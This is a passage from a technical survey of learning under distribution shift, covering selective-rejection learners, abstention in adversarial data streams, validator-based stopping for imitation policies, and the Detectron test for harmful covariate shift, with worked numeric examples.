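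This test accepts or rejects the whole test distribution, as in TDS learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give a faster test for intersections of halfspaces under a Gaussian P, provided neither label is very rare. They prove that any intersection close to h under P can differ from h only near h's boundary or far from the origin. The learner therefore only needs to count the test inputs in those regions, which takes polynomial time. Training can still take time exponential in the number of halfspaces. Because the property holds for each input separately, rejecting only the inputs in those regions would presumably work too.

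### Filtering out single inputs

Requiring averages to match closely is too strict for PQ learning, because a tiny shift can lead to the rejection of a whole test set. Such a test also doesn't show which inputs to remove. In 2024, Goel and colleagues replaced it with a filter that only requires the averages of squared polynomials not to be much larger on the accepted test inputs than under the training distribution P.

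The filter first discards test inputs at which some polynomial with an average square of 1 under P takes an enormous value. It then repeats two steps:

1. Among the polynomials with an average square of 1 under P, find the one with the largest average square over the remaining test inputs. Stop if this average is below a fixed limit.
2. Otherwise, find a threshold τ such that inputs with p(x)² > τ are many times more common in the test set than under P, and reject all of them.

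Such a threshold must exist. The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve that gives, for each τ, the share of inputs whose value exceeds τ. If the test set's curve were never more than R times as high as P's, the test set's average would be at most R times P's average.

The filter rejects few inputs from P because each rejected region is much more common in the test set than under P. For a chosen α, the rejection rate under P is at most α times the total variation distance between P and Q, plus a small term. However, the average square of any low-degree polynomial over accepted inputs from Q can be up to 200/α times its average under P.

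To get a PQ learner, Goel and colleagues fit a polynomial to the training labels by least squares and use its sign to predict. The proof bounds the squared distance between this polynomial and f by the squares of two polynomials, one of which is the sandwiching gap. The filter keeps both small on the accepted inputs. This argument needs L2 sandwiching with bounded coefficients. Low-degree polynomials must also rarely take extreme values under P, which is true for Gaussian and other log-concave distributions and for the uniform distribution on bits. The learner also works against an adversary who replaces test inputs, as in the transductive setting.

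### Iterative Chow Filtering

In May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that L1 sandwiching is enough. Their algorithm, Iterative Chow Filtering, combines the filter with the learner's classifier h, as the 2024 discrepancy test did.

Their example with P uniform from −1 to 1 and Q uniform from 0 to 1 shows why exact matching is too strict. If h assigns 1 to every number from 0 upwards and 0 to every negative number, its average under P is 1/2. A learner that rejects only a small share of P must accept nearly all numbers from 0 to 1, so the average of h over accepted inputs from Q is close to 1. No acceptable S can therefore make the two averages match. But Q is never more than twice as dense as P, so the average of any non-negative polynomial times h is at most twice as large under Q as under P. An algorithm that allows the averages to differ by a factor of 2 therefore doesn't need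 to reject anything.

Let r be the rejection rate that the developer allows under P, and let R be 1/r. The full learner works as follows:

1. Fit a polynomial to the training labels by minimising the average absolute error, and turn it into a classifier h by applying a cutoff.
2. Discard the test inputs at which any permitted polynomial takes an enormous value.
3. Consider separately the inputs that h labels 1 and those it labels 0. For each group, take the low-degree polynomials whose absolute value, counted only on that group, averages at most about ε/R under P. Find the group and polynomial with the largest average over the accepted test inputs.
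4. If this average is at most ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, find a threshold τ such that the inputs in the group with |p(x)| > τ are at least R times as common among the accepted test inputs as under P. Reject them and return to step 3.

Step 3 is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. Each round removes a separate part of the test set, and that part's probability under P is at most 1/R times its share of the test set. These shares add up to at most 1, so the rejection rate under P is at most about 1/R, which is r.

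The 20-bit rule shows how this prevents errors. Only about one input in a million from P is positive, so 10,000 training labels are probably all 0, and h predicts 0 everywhere. Suppose 10% of inputs from Q have all 20 bits equal to 1 and the rest come from P. With r = 5%, R is 20. The product of the first ten bits averages about 0.1% under P and about 10% under Q, a ratio of roughly 100. Rejecting the inputs where this product is 1 removes every error and excludes about 0.1% of inputs from P. The optimisation may find a different polynomial, but it can't stop while this product still violates the limit.

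Rejectron would search for a conjunction that fits the training data and assigns 1 to many test inputs. Iterative Chow Filtering searches only for a polynomial, which need not correspond to any classifier in C. It may therefore reject inputs on which every classifier that fits the training data agrees, and it doesn't produce a competing classifier that would explain the rejection to a moderator.

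### The error bound with imperfect labels

The three-step argument for the discrepancy test also gives the error bound here, except that the averages under Q may be up to R times as large as those under P. For the joint error λ, split as before into λ_train and λ_test, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\mathrm{err}_Q\ \le\ \lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac{\lambda_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{opt}}{r}+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{rej}_P\le r,$$

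where opt is the lowest training error of any classifier in C. If the problem is realizable, only ε remains. Errors in the test labels count once, while errors in the training labels count 1/r times.

Suppose the best joint classifier is wrong on 2% of each distribution, and the developer allows a rejection rate of 20%. The error rate is at most 22% plus ε. For the same amount of noise, the theorem for Rejectron guarantees only an error rate of at most 44% and a rejection rate of at most 80%, even with unlimited data, but it holds for every P. The 2024 filter has a bound of order λ/r, with an unspecified constant factor.

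### Running times and their limits

The running time is polynomial in k^ℓ, where ℓ is the L1 sandwiching degree for a gap of about εr/8. The table compares the new running times with the best earlier ones for constant ε and r. A polynomial threshold function outputs 1 wherever a given polynomial is positive. A circuit of size s and depth t has s logic gates in t layers.

| Concept class | P | Iterative Chow Filtering | Earlier PQ learners |
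|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-2 polynomial thresholds | Uniform on bits | polynomial in k | $2^{O(k)}$ |
| Constant-degree polynomial thresholds | Gaussian | polynomial in k | $2^{\mathrm{poly}(k)}$ |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave | polynomial in k | none |
| DNF formulas with s terms | Uniform on bits | $k^{O(\log^2 s)}$ | $k^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform on bits | $k^{(\log s)^{O(t)}}$ | $k^{\sqrt s\,(\log s)^{O(t)}}$, formulas only |

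The result for DNF formulas is the most striking because there is evidence that they are hard to learn under arbitrary P. Under uniform P, the new learner's guarantees come close to the best ones for ordinary PAC learning.

None of these running times is practical yet. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a million terms falls from 1,000 to about 400, but for fewer than about 65,000 terms it doesn't fall at all. "Polynomial in k" also leaves out the dependence on accuracy. For degree-2 thresholds on bits, the proven degree is of order 1/(εr)⁹, so the exponent is around 10¹⁸ when ε and r are both 10%. For noise-free halfspaces under a Gaussian P, the specialised method of Goel and colleagues is much faster.

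Lower-degree sandwiching polynomials would speed up these learners without any change to the filters. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) studies concepts that depend on only a few directions and have smooth boundaries. For a function of t such concepts, each depending on j directions, it gives sandwiching polynomials of degree of order σ²t⁵j³ under a Gaussian P at constant accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, where σ measures the smoothness. This degree doesn't grow with the number of coordinates.

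Some classes remain hard to learn even when P is known. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* proves that for convex sets under a Gaussian P in k dimensions, even a learner that may reject the whole test distribution needs at least 2^(0.04k) training or test inputs once k is large. In 1,000 dimensions that is about a trillion. The same bound holds under uniform random bits for monotone functions, whose label never changes from 1 to 0 when a bit changes from 0 to 1. Any PQ learner for these classes also needs exponentially many inputs.

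The filters need only samples from P, so a developer could run them on any data without knowing a formula for P. But their guarantees require low-degree sandwiching polynomials under P, and the known ones are for Gaussian, log-concave and uniform distributions, which are very different from the distributions of photographs or medical scans. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning needs such polynomials.

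## Inputs and decisions that arrive one at a time

Rejectron and many of the methods above examine a batch of test inputs before deciding about any of them. Some systems can't wait for a batch. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that reaches a fork in a program before it knows which branch to take. It can guess and start on one branch, which saves time if the guess is right and wastes work if it is wrong, or it can abstain and wait. Either way, the correct branch is revealed a moment later.

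### A stream with injected inputs

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, introduced a model for such streams. An adversary first chooses a target f from the concept class C and a distribution P of ordinary, "clean" inputs. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input. An injected input can be anything. Otherwise the input is a fresh random draw from P, which the adversary can't see in advance.
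2. The learner sees the input x and predicts 0, predicts 1 or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label f(x).

The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary injected, and the adversary may inject as many as it likes. Two numbers measure the learner's performance:

- **Mistakes:** the rounds, clean or injected, in which it predicts the wrong label.
- **Clean abstentions:** the rounds in which it abstains on an input from P.

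The learner is not penalized for abstaining on an injected input. In the processor example, it is acceptable for an attacker's program to run no faster than it would on a processor that never guesses, as long as ordinary programs run faster. A learner that always abstains makes no mistakes, but it is penalized for every clean input.

The learner's only training data are the labeled inputs from earlier rounds, and the adversary may have chosen most of those inputs. Injected inputs can therefore corrupt the training data and attack the predictions at the same time, even though every label is correct.

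### Why thresholds need abstention

Suppose the adversary picks a target threshold between 0 and 1 uniformly at random and injects an input in every round, starting with 0.5. If the label is 1, the threshold is at most 0.5, and the next input is 0.25. If the label is 0, the next input is 0.75. The adversary keeps submitting the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold, so each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, regardless of the earlier labels. A learner that must always answer makes about 500,000 mistakes in a million rounds. If all the inputs came from P, ERM would make only on the order of log T mistakes.

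The VC dimension of thresholds is only 1, so it doesn't predict this failure. The relevant measure for adversarial streams is the **Littlestone dimension**. It is the largest number of inputs an adversary can submit, choosing each one after seeing the previous labels, such that every possible sequence of labels fits some classifier in the class. For thresholds it is infinite, because the adversary can keep halving the range of possible thresholds forever.

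The zero-error rule works well for thresholds when the learner may abstain. It makes no mistakes and abstains only on inputs between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The i-th clean input can fall in this gap only if it is the closest clean input so far on its side of the threshold. At most two of the first i clean inputs are the closest on their side, and all i are equally likely to have come last, so the probability is at most 2/i. Over a million rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is therefore fewer than 28. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap, so they don't raise this bound.

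For intervals, the zero-error rule may abstain on every new input, as in the earlier examples with all labels 0. Goel and colleagues describe a general criterion, due to Hanneke, that uses the **star number** of a class. This is the largest number of inputs for which there is some classifier h₀ and, for each input, a classifier in the class that differs from h₀ on that input and on none of the others. Thresholds have a star number of 2. Intervals have an infinite star number, because h₀ can be the empty interval and each of the other classifiers can be a tiny interval around one input. When P is unknown, the zero-error rule can guarantee a vanishing share of clean abstentions only if the star number is finite.

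A learner that is allowed an occasional mistake can do much better on intervals. It looks at the nearest labelled input on each side of the new one, treating the far ends of the line as labelled 0. If the labels match, it predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. It makes at most one mistake, because a wrong 0 reveals where the interval is. It abstains only near the interval's two endpoints, so it has at most about twice as many clean abstentions as the threshold learner.

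### Abstaining when both labels leave much undetermined

This interval rule depends on the order of the line. To extend it to other classes, Goel and colleagues measure how much the version space V leaves undetermined. V **shatters** a set of inputs if its classifiers can label the set in every possible way. Suppose for now that the learner knows P, and let

$$\rho_k(V)=\Pr_{x_1,\dots,x_k\sim P}[V\text{ shatters }x_1,\dots,x_k].$$

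For k = 1, this is the probability of the disagreement region. For k above the VC dimension d, it is zero.

When x arrives, let V₀ be the classifiers in V that assign 0 to x, and V₁ those that assign 1. If both sets have a large shattering probability compared with V, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label whose set has the larger shattering probability. If the prediction is wrong, the learner is left with the other set, so every mistake substantially lowers the shattering probability of the version space.

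For example, let C be all intervals and P uniform from 0 to 1. Intervals shatter any two points, so ρ₂ is 1 at the start. Suppose the first input is 0.1. The intervals that leave out 0.1 shatter a pair only if both points are on the same side of 0.1, which has probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. The intervals that contain 0.1 shatter a pair only if the points are on opposite sides, which has probability 0.18. The learner predicts 0, whereas the zero-error rule would have abstained. If the prediction is wrong, ρ₂ drops from 1 to 0.18.

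Clean inputs rarely leave both version spaces large. If V₀ and V₁ both shatter the same k inputs, then V shatters the k + 1 inputs formed by adding x. When V shatters far fewer sets of k + 1 random inputs than sets of k, a random x seldom has this property. An adversary can easily find an x that does, but the learner is not penalized for abstaining on it.

The 2023 algorithm works with one value of k at a time, starting at k = d. It abstains if both version spaces keep at least 60% of ρₖ, and moves down to k − 1 once ρₖ falls below T^(−k). At the end it uses the zero-error rule in a disagreement region that has become very unlikely under P. Each value of k allows on the order of k log T mistakes, so the total is of order d² log T. The expected number of clean abstentions is at most 6d. Heinzler's master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy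 Settings* (2025), corrected some inaccuracies in the original argument and extended the zero-error approach for thresholds to randomly wrong labels.

### One potential for all values of k

Goel and colleagues conjectured that order d log T mistakes would be enough, and Blanchard and colleagues proved it in November 2026. Their learner adds up all the shattering probabilities in a single **weighted shattering potential**:

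$$\Theta_\beta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

The term for k = 0 is 1 if V contains a classifier. The learner abstains if Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) are both above three quarters of Θ(V). Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger potential. It updates V only after a mistake.

The limit on mistakes follows in three steps:

1. At the start, the potential is at most 1 + β + … + β^d, which is at most (1 + β)^d.
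2. A mistake leaves the learner with the smaller potential, which is at most three quarters of the previous one.
3. The target never leaves V, so the potential never falls below 1. After M mistakes, (3/4)^M (1 + β)^d must therefore still be at least 1.

The limit on clean abstentions takes four:

1. Draw k inputs from P. If V₀ and V₁ both shatter them, V shatters them with and without x. If only one does, V still shatters them without x. Adding this up over all k, with the weights, gives Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) ≤ Θ(V) + E(x), where E(x) is the sum of βᵏ times the probability that V shatters x together with k draws.
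2. If the learner abstains, the left side is above 1.5 · Θ(V), so E(x) is above half of Θ(V).
3. If x is clean, then x and the k draws are k + 1 draws from P. The average of E(x) is therefore the sum of βᵏρₖ₊₁(V), which is at most Θ(V)/β.
4. By Markov's inequality, E(x) exceeds half of Θ(V) with probability at most 2/β.

Together, these arguments give

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{clean abstentions}]\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

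Let d = 1, T = 1,000,000 and β = T. The learner then makes at most 48 mistakes and, in expectation, abstains on at most two clean inputs, however many inputs the adversary injects. Both limits hold even if the adversary reacts to the learner's earlier answers. Raising d to 10 raises the mistake limit to 480 and leaves the abstention limit at two. For d = 10, the 2023 bounds allow about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions on clean inputs.

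For thresholds, the potential is 1 + T · g, where g is the probability under P of the gap that earlier mistakes have left. A new input in the gap splits it in two, and the input's label determines which part remains. The learner abstains only when g is below one in a million. Above that, it predicts the label that would leave the larger part, so each mistake at least halves g. The learner therefore makes at most 22 mistakes, fewer than the general bound of 48. If an adversary keeps halving the gap, the learner soon only abstains, without penalty.

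### When the clean distribution is unknown

A learner usually doesn't know P, and the stream is a poor sample of it because any share of the inputs may be injected. In 2023, Goel and colleagues gave algorithms that don't require P only for classes with VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. For VC dimension 1, the total number of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs was of order √(T log T), far more than log T.

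Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved in February 2026 that a loss of order √T is unavoidable even for VC dimension 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree. For a million rounds, every node has 1,000 nodes directly below it. Each classifier assigns 1 to the nodes on one path from top to bottom and 0 to all others. The adversary does the following:

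1. It picks a path at random and divides the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000.
2. In each block, the inputs are random choices from the 1,000 nodes directly below the path's current node. Exactly one of these has the label 1, and the next block continues from there.
3. One block, chosen at random, is the clean one, and the adversary injects all the others.

The blocks look the same to the learner whichever one is clean. When a node appears for the first time and the learner has not yet seen the block's positive node, predicting 0 is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000. Abstaining adds to the loss only if the block is clean, which also has probability 1/1,000. The learner faces this choice about 430 times per block on average, so over 1,000 blocks every learner has a total expected loss of at least about 430. With P known, the total is at most 50.

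For all other classes of finite VC dimension, it was unclear whether learning without P was possible. Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first general guarantee in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs a separate candidate learner for every small set of rounds that might be clean, and combines the candidates' predictions by a form of majority vote. At least one candidate has guessed correctly which rounds are clean, so the algorithm doesn't try to identify the clean inputs itself. For any α from 0 to 1/3, it makes about T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) clean abstentions, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With α = 1/4, both grow like T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million rounds if we ignore constants, logarithms and d. Edelman and Goel had the better rate of T^(2/3), but only for linear classifiers in the plane.

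Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap in November for adversaries who fix their injections in advance. For every α from 0 up to but not including 1, their learner achieves

$$\text{mistakes}=O(T^{\alpha}),\qquad \mathbb E[\text{clean abstentions}]=O(d\,T^{1-\alpha}).$$

They also prove that every VC dimension has some class on which no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With d = 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, again ignoring constants, a developer can choose about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions on clean inputs, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 such abstentions. For general d, the best balance is of order √(dT).

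Their learner replaces probabilities under P with a count over the stream so far. A set U of earlier rounds is open if, for every possible labeling of the inputs in U, some classifier in C produces that labeling and matches the recorded labels in all other earlier rounds. The potential is the sum of β^|U| over all open sets, including the empty one, where β is now small. The learner compares the potentials for the two possible labels of x using the same three-quarters rule.

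The count of open sets should be used because using the share of sets that are open would be a mistake. An adversary could inject thousands of copies of an input whose label is already known. None of the copies would be open, so the share would fall towards zero, while the count would stay the same because nothing new had been settled.

Each new labelled input multiplies the potential by at most 1 + β, and each mistake reduces it to at most three quarters of its previous value. Since the potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most about 3.5 · βT.

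The bound on clean abstentions relies on clean inputs being equally likely to arrive in any order. In any labelled history, there are only about 2d/β inputs for which the learner would have abstained if that input had arrived last. The learner therefore abstains on the i-th clean input with probability at most about 2d/(βi). With d = 1, a million rounds and β = 0.001, this version guarantees at most 3,462 mistakes and about 14,500 expected clean abstentions. Giving older rounds more weight removes the remaining factor of log T from the abstention bound.

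The reshuffling argument fails if the adversary chooses injections in response to earlier clean inputs, because a different order would then produce different injections. For such adversaries there are guarantees only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers in p dimensions, where the bounds grow by a factor of up to p⁵ log⁵ T. For a million rounds, log⁵ T alone is about 500,000, so the stated bound on clean abstentions is useful only for much longer streams. Whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable against these adversaries is still open.

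Some systems never learn the correct label after abstaining, such as a platform that hides an image instead of having someone check it. Blanchard and colleagues show that, when injections are fixed in advance, the missing labels weaken the guarantee by only a constant factor and an additional term of order d log³ T. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because calculating the potentials typically takes time exponential in d.

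### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced an older model, usually called **KWIK**, in which an adversary chooses every input. A KWIK learner must be accurate whenever it answers, and its score is the number of times it answers "I don't know". The model was designed for reinforcement learning, where a program's own actions affect which examples it sees next. The longer journal version (Li, Littman and colleagues, 2011) applies it to learning good behaviour from little experience.

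The requirement is very strict when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose the candidate classifiers are thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, including one that labels every number 0. The adversary submits 1, 2, 3 and so on, always with the label 0. Each new number could still be the first with label 1, so the learner has to answer "I don't know" 1,000 times. On an infinite domain, there may be no limit on how often it has to give that answer.

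*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that may make a few mistakes as well as answer "I don't know". In this example, where the class has 1,001 classifiers, allowing one mistake reduces the worst-case number of "I don't know" answers from 1,000 to at most 61. For each input, the learner splits the classifiers that are still possible by the label they assign. If the smaller group has more than 32 members, the learner answers "I don't know", and the correct label then eliminates at least 33 classifiers. This can happen at most 30 times. If the smaller group has 32 members or fewer, the learner predicts the larger group's label. If that prediction is wrong, at most 32 classifiers remain, and the learner can avoid any further mistakes with at most 31 more "I don't know" answers.

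### Policies that stop when a validator disagrees

A **policy** is a rule that chooses an action in each state, such as a steering command for each view of the road. In imitation learning, a program learns a policy from recordings of an expert. One wrong action can take the program into states that no recording contains, so it may need to stop partway through a run.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel and colleagues give the learner recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's states in a test environment. For example, public dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but not the steering commands. The expert is the same in both environments, but actions may have different effects, as when a road is icy. The learner should rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, its cost before stopping should be at most slightly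 higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends Rejectron to whole runs. For experts who always act the same way in the same state, it works as follows:

1. Find the version space, which here contains all policies in the class that match every recorded action of the expert. Choose one of them as the base policy.
2. Use the test recordings to choose a small set of validators from the version space.
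3. Run the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop before the first action on which one of them disagrees.

The validators only need to catch the first time the base policy departs from the expert. Until then, the expert could have produced the same run, and the test recordings show what such runs look like.

### Why a small set of validators is enough

For each policy in the version space, the alarm time on a test recording is the first step at which that policy disagrees with the base policy. The expert's alarm time is the first step at which the base policy would make a mistake. The learner can't compute the expert's alarm time, so it needs validators whose earliest alarm is almost never later than that of any policy in the version space.

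The earlier game between a challenger and a defender extends from single inputs to whole recordings. The challenger now wins on a recording if its policy's alarm comes strictly before those of all K validators. When all K + 1 policies are drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the strictly earliest alarm, so the challenger wins with probability at most 1/(K + 1). By the minimax theorem, one distribution over sets of K validators achieves the same bound against every policy in the version space, including the expert's. Therefore, on average, the base policy departs from the expert before any validator raises an alarm on at most 1/(K + 1) of the test recordings.

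Twenty validators bring this share below 5%, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. As before, the algorithm combines several such sets.

The proof shows only that a suitable distribution exists. To find one, SeqRejectron plays the game repeatedly. In each round, the challenger puts more weight on policies that the current validators miss, and the defender draws a new set from the challenger's latest distribution. Together, the sets drawn approximate such a distribution.

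### The cost of long runs

A simpler method would apply Rejectron separately at each of the H steps of a run. But a run goes wrong if any step does, so the tolerance at each step has to be about H times smaller. Rejectron's data requirement grows with the inverse square of its tolerance, which introduces a factor of H². Let |Π| be the number of policies in the class and C the largest possible total cost of a run. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of recordings needed for a tolerance of ε are

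$$\text{Rejectron at each step: }\ \frac{H^2C^2\ln|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{SeqRejectron: }\ \frac{C^2\ln|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a run of 1,000 steps, the stepwise method needs about a million times as many recordings.

The length of the run can still matter indirectly, because C equals H if every step can add a cost of 1, and ln|Π| grows with H if the class allows a different rule at each step. SeqRejectron avoids both effects when, for example, only a crash counts as a cost and the same network chooses the actions at every step.

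The constants are large. One example is a class of a million policies, with C = 1 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. With 280 validators and about 156,000 recordings from each environment, the theorem limits the stopping rate in training to 5% and the excess cost in the test environment to about 17.5%, apart from a small computational error.

These guarantees weaken if no policy in the class matches the expert. Let Δ be the smallest value for which some policy in the class departs from the expert at some point in at most a share Δ of the runs in each environment. Even with unlimited data, the upper bounds on the stopping rate and excess cost of an adapted version of SeqRejectron are then of order √Δ · C, or about 10% for Δ = 1% and C = 1. The same result holds when the recordings in the two environments come from different experts.

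### Experts who act at random

An expert may also choose between actions at random. Two policies can then differ slightly at every step without any clear disagreement. SeqRejectron therefore adds up the differences over the run. It measures the difference between two distributions p and q over actions by the squared **Hellinger distance**,

$$d_H^2(p,q)=1-\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)},$$

and stops when the total for any validator exceeds a limit θ. Suppose the base policy turns left half the time, and a validator would do so 60% of the time. Each such step adds about 0.005, so with θ = 0.1 the run stops at the twentieth. If the validator's probability is 51%, it takes about 2,000 steps. For policies that never act at random, each step adds either 0 or 1, and a limit below 1 gives the original rule.

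Random experts require more data, as the earlier lower bound of order 1/ε³ shows. A calculation with ε = 2% suggests where the third power comes from. Suppose a group of states makes up 2% of the training distribution and all of the test distribution, and the expert turns left there with probability either 49% or 51%. A learner that always stops in these states stops 2% of the time in training. Acting on the wrong probability can raise the cost by 2%. Telling the two probabilities apart takes roughly 1/0.02² = 2,500 observations from this group, and only one training example in 50 belongs to it. The learner therefore needs about 125,000 examples, which is 1/0.02³.

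The known upper bound for whole runs is of order 1/ε⁵ labelled recordings, which still leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds. The upper bound falls to 1/ε³ if the expert's random choices hardly affect the total cost and the expert takes over when the policy stops. The second condition also makes the guarantee more useful, because the limit then covers the cost of the whole run, including the expert's part. A limit only on costs before stopping would allow the policy to stop just before an unavoidable crash.

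Goel and colleagues tried the random version on LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing simulation. The training environment had no wind, while the test environment had wind from one side and a stronger initial push. In each of 20 trials, the learner received 30 recordings from each environment and used three validators. With θ = 2, it almost never handed over to the expert in the training environment but often did so in the test environment, which kept the cost below that of the base policy alone. Adding validators made handovers more frequent, though the effect soon levelled off. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers replaced the game with a heuristic that sampled policies that roughly fitted the training data and picked those that differed most from the base policy on the test recordings.

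## Training neural networks to disagree in order to detect a harmful shift

A hospital that uses a sepsis predictor has to decide whether to trust its prediction for each patient, and also whether to keep using it at all. For the second decision, it can check whether unlabeled data from a batch of recent patients gives reason to doubt the model. An alarm may lead staff to audit, retrain or switch off the model, but it does not identify which predictions are wrong. TDS learning also gives one verdict on the whole test distribution Q, but its efficient algorithms need assumptions about P that medical data rarely satisfy. The methods in this section have weaker guarantees, but they work with ordinary neural networks and decision trees.

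A monitor that reacted to every change in the inputs would raise too many alarms. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. The network was almost equally accurate at every angle they tried between −5 and 85 degrees, so a batch rotated by 30 degrees differs from the training data but gives no reason to withdraw the network. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan call a covariate shift harmful if several classifiers that are accurate on the training distribution P disagree with each other more often on the new distribution Q than on P. By this definition, a shift can be harmful even if the model in use happens to label every new input correctly.

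### Detectron

Their method, Detectron, adapts Rejectron, the algorithm behind the first PQ learning guarantee. Rejectron handles only two labels, needs an artificial dataset of about n² rows, and has no safeguard against overfitting. Detectron starts with a copy of the model in use, h, and continues training it on the labelled training inputs and the unlabelled batch. The result is a **constrained disagreement classifier** g, which should do three things:

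- label the training inputs correctly,
- stay about as accurate as h on fresh inputs from P,
- differ from h on as many inputs in the batch as possible.

With two labels, the learner can flip h's label on each batch input, as Rejectron does. For N labels, let q_c be the probability that g gives to label c for an input x. Ginsberg and colleagues use the **disagreement cross-entropy**,

$$\tilde\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq h(x)}\log q_c ,$$

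which is lowest when g gives h's label no probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other labels. A more obvious choice would be to maximise the ordinary cross-entropy for h's label. But that quantity has no upper limit, so training could keep improving it on one input and neglect the others.

The full loss adds the ordinary cross-entropy on the training inputs to λ times the disagreement cross-entropy on the batch, with

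$$\lambda=\frac{1}{|Q|+1},$$

where |Q| is the number of inputs in the batch. A counting argument explains this weight. Suppose g earns 1 for each training input it labels correctly and λ for each disagreement with h on the batch. With 50 batch inputs, λ is 1/51, so disagreeing on all 50 earns 50/51, which is less than g would lose by giving up one training input. Rejectron's weight of n + 1 on training inputs has the same purpose. The argument is only a guide here, because a network minimises cross-entropy, which changes smoothly, and does not count labels. Detectron therefore also checks g on held-out inputs from P and stops training if its accuracy falls by more than 5%.

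Decision trees can't use this loss directly, so Detectron adds each batch input to their training data N − 1 times, once for each label except the one h predicts, and gives each copy a weight of 1/(N − 1).

Like Rejectron, Detectron then removes the inputs on which g differs from h and trains another classifier on the rest, up to five in total. The disagreement rate φ is the share of the batch on which at least one of these classifiers differs from h.

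To test whether φ is high, Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 batches of the same size from P that h has not seen. It raises an alarm if φ for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of the 100 resulting values. For example, if the ensemble disagrees with h on at most 8 of 20 inputs from P in 95 of the 100 runs, Detectron raises an alarm only if they disagree on at least 9 inputs in the new batch. When Q equals P, the false-alarm rate is about 5%. A second version of the test averages the predictions of h and the ensemble, and measures how evenly each average is spread over the labels (its entropy).

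### What Theorem 1 covers

The theorem in the same paper concerns a simpler test, which evaluates g on fresh inputs. Take n unseen inputs from P and n from Q, and count how often g and h disagree on each group. Theorem 1 states that P and Q must differ if the count for Q is the larger one with probability above

$$p^*=\frac12\left(1-4^{-n}\binom{2n}{n}\right).$$

If P equals Q, both counts have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be larger. The probability that Q's count is larger is therefore half the probability that the counts differ. Ties are rarest when g and h disagree on half of all inputs, and the probability of a tie is then the term subtracted in the formula. For n = 10, this term is 184,756/1,048,576, or about 0.18, so p\* is about 0.41. A single comparison in which Q has more disagreements is therefore weak evidence of a shift, since it can happen 41% of the time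 without one.

Detectron trains and evaluates g on the same inputs instead of using this test, because the test would split a batch of ten into only five inputs for training and five for evaluation. The theorem doesn't cover Detectron's procedure, which controls false alarms entirely by comparing the batch with familiar ones.

### Detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts that lower a model's performance:

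- **Photographs.** A network trained on CIFAR-10 was 87% accurate on familiar images and 77% accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made in nearly the same way.
- **Tissue slides.** A cancer detector trained on Camelyon17 slides from three hospitals fell from 93% to 81% on slides from another hospital.
- **Heart disease.** Boosted decision trees trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary scored 0.88 there, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and 0.70 on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.

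The table gives the share of 100 random batches from the shifted data that raised an alarm, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The baseline row shows the best of seven other tests for each batch size.

| Shift | Test | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| | Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Best baseline | 33% | 52% | 74% |
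| Tissue slides | Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best baseline | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Heart disease | Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| | Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best baseline | 15% | 51% | 98% |

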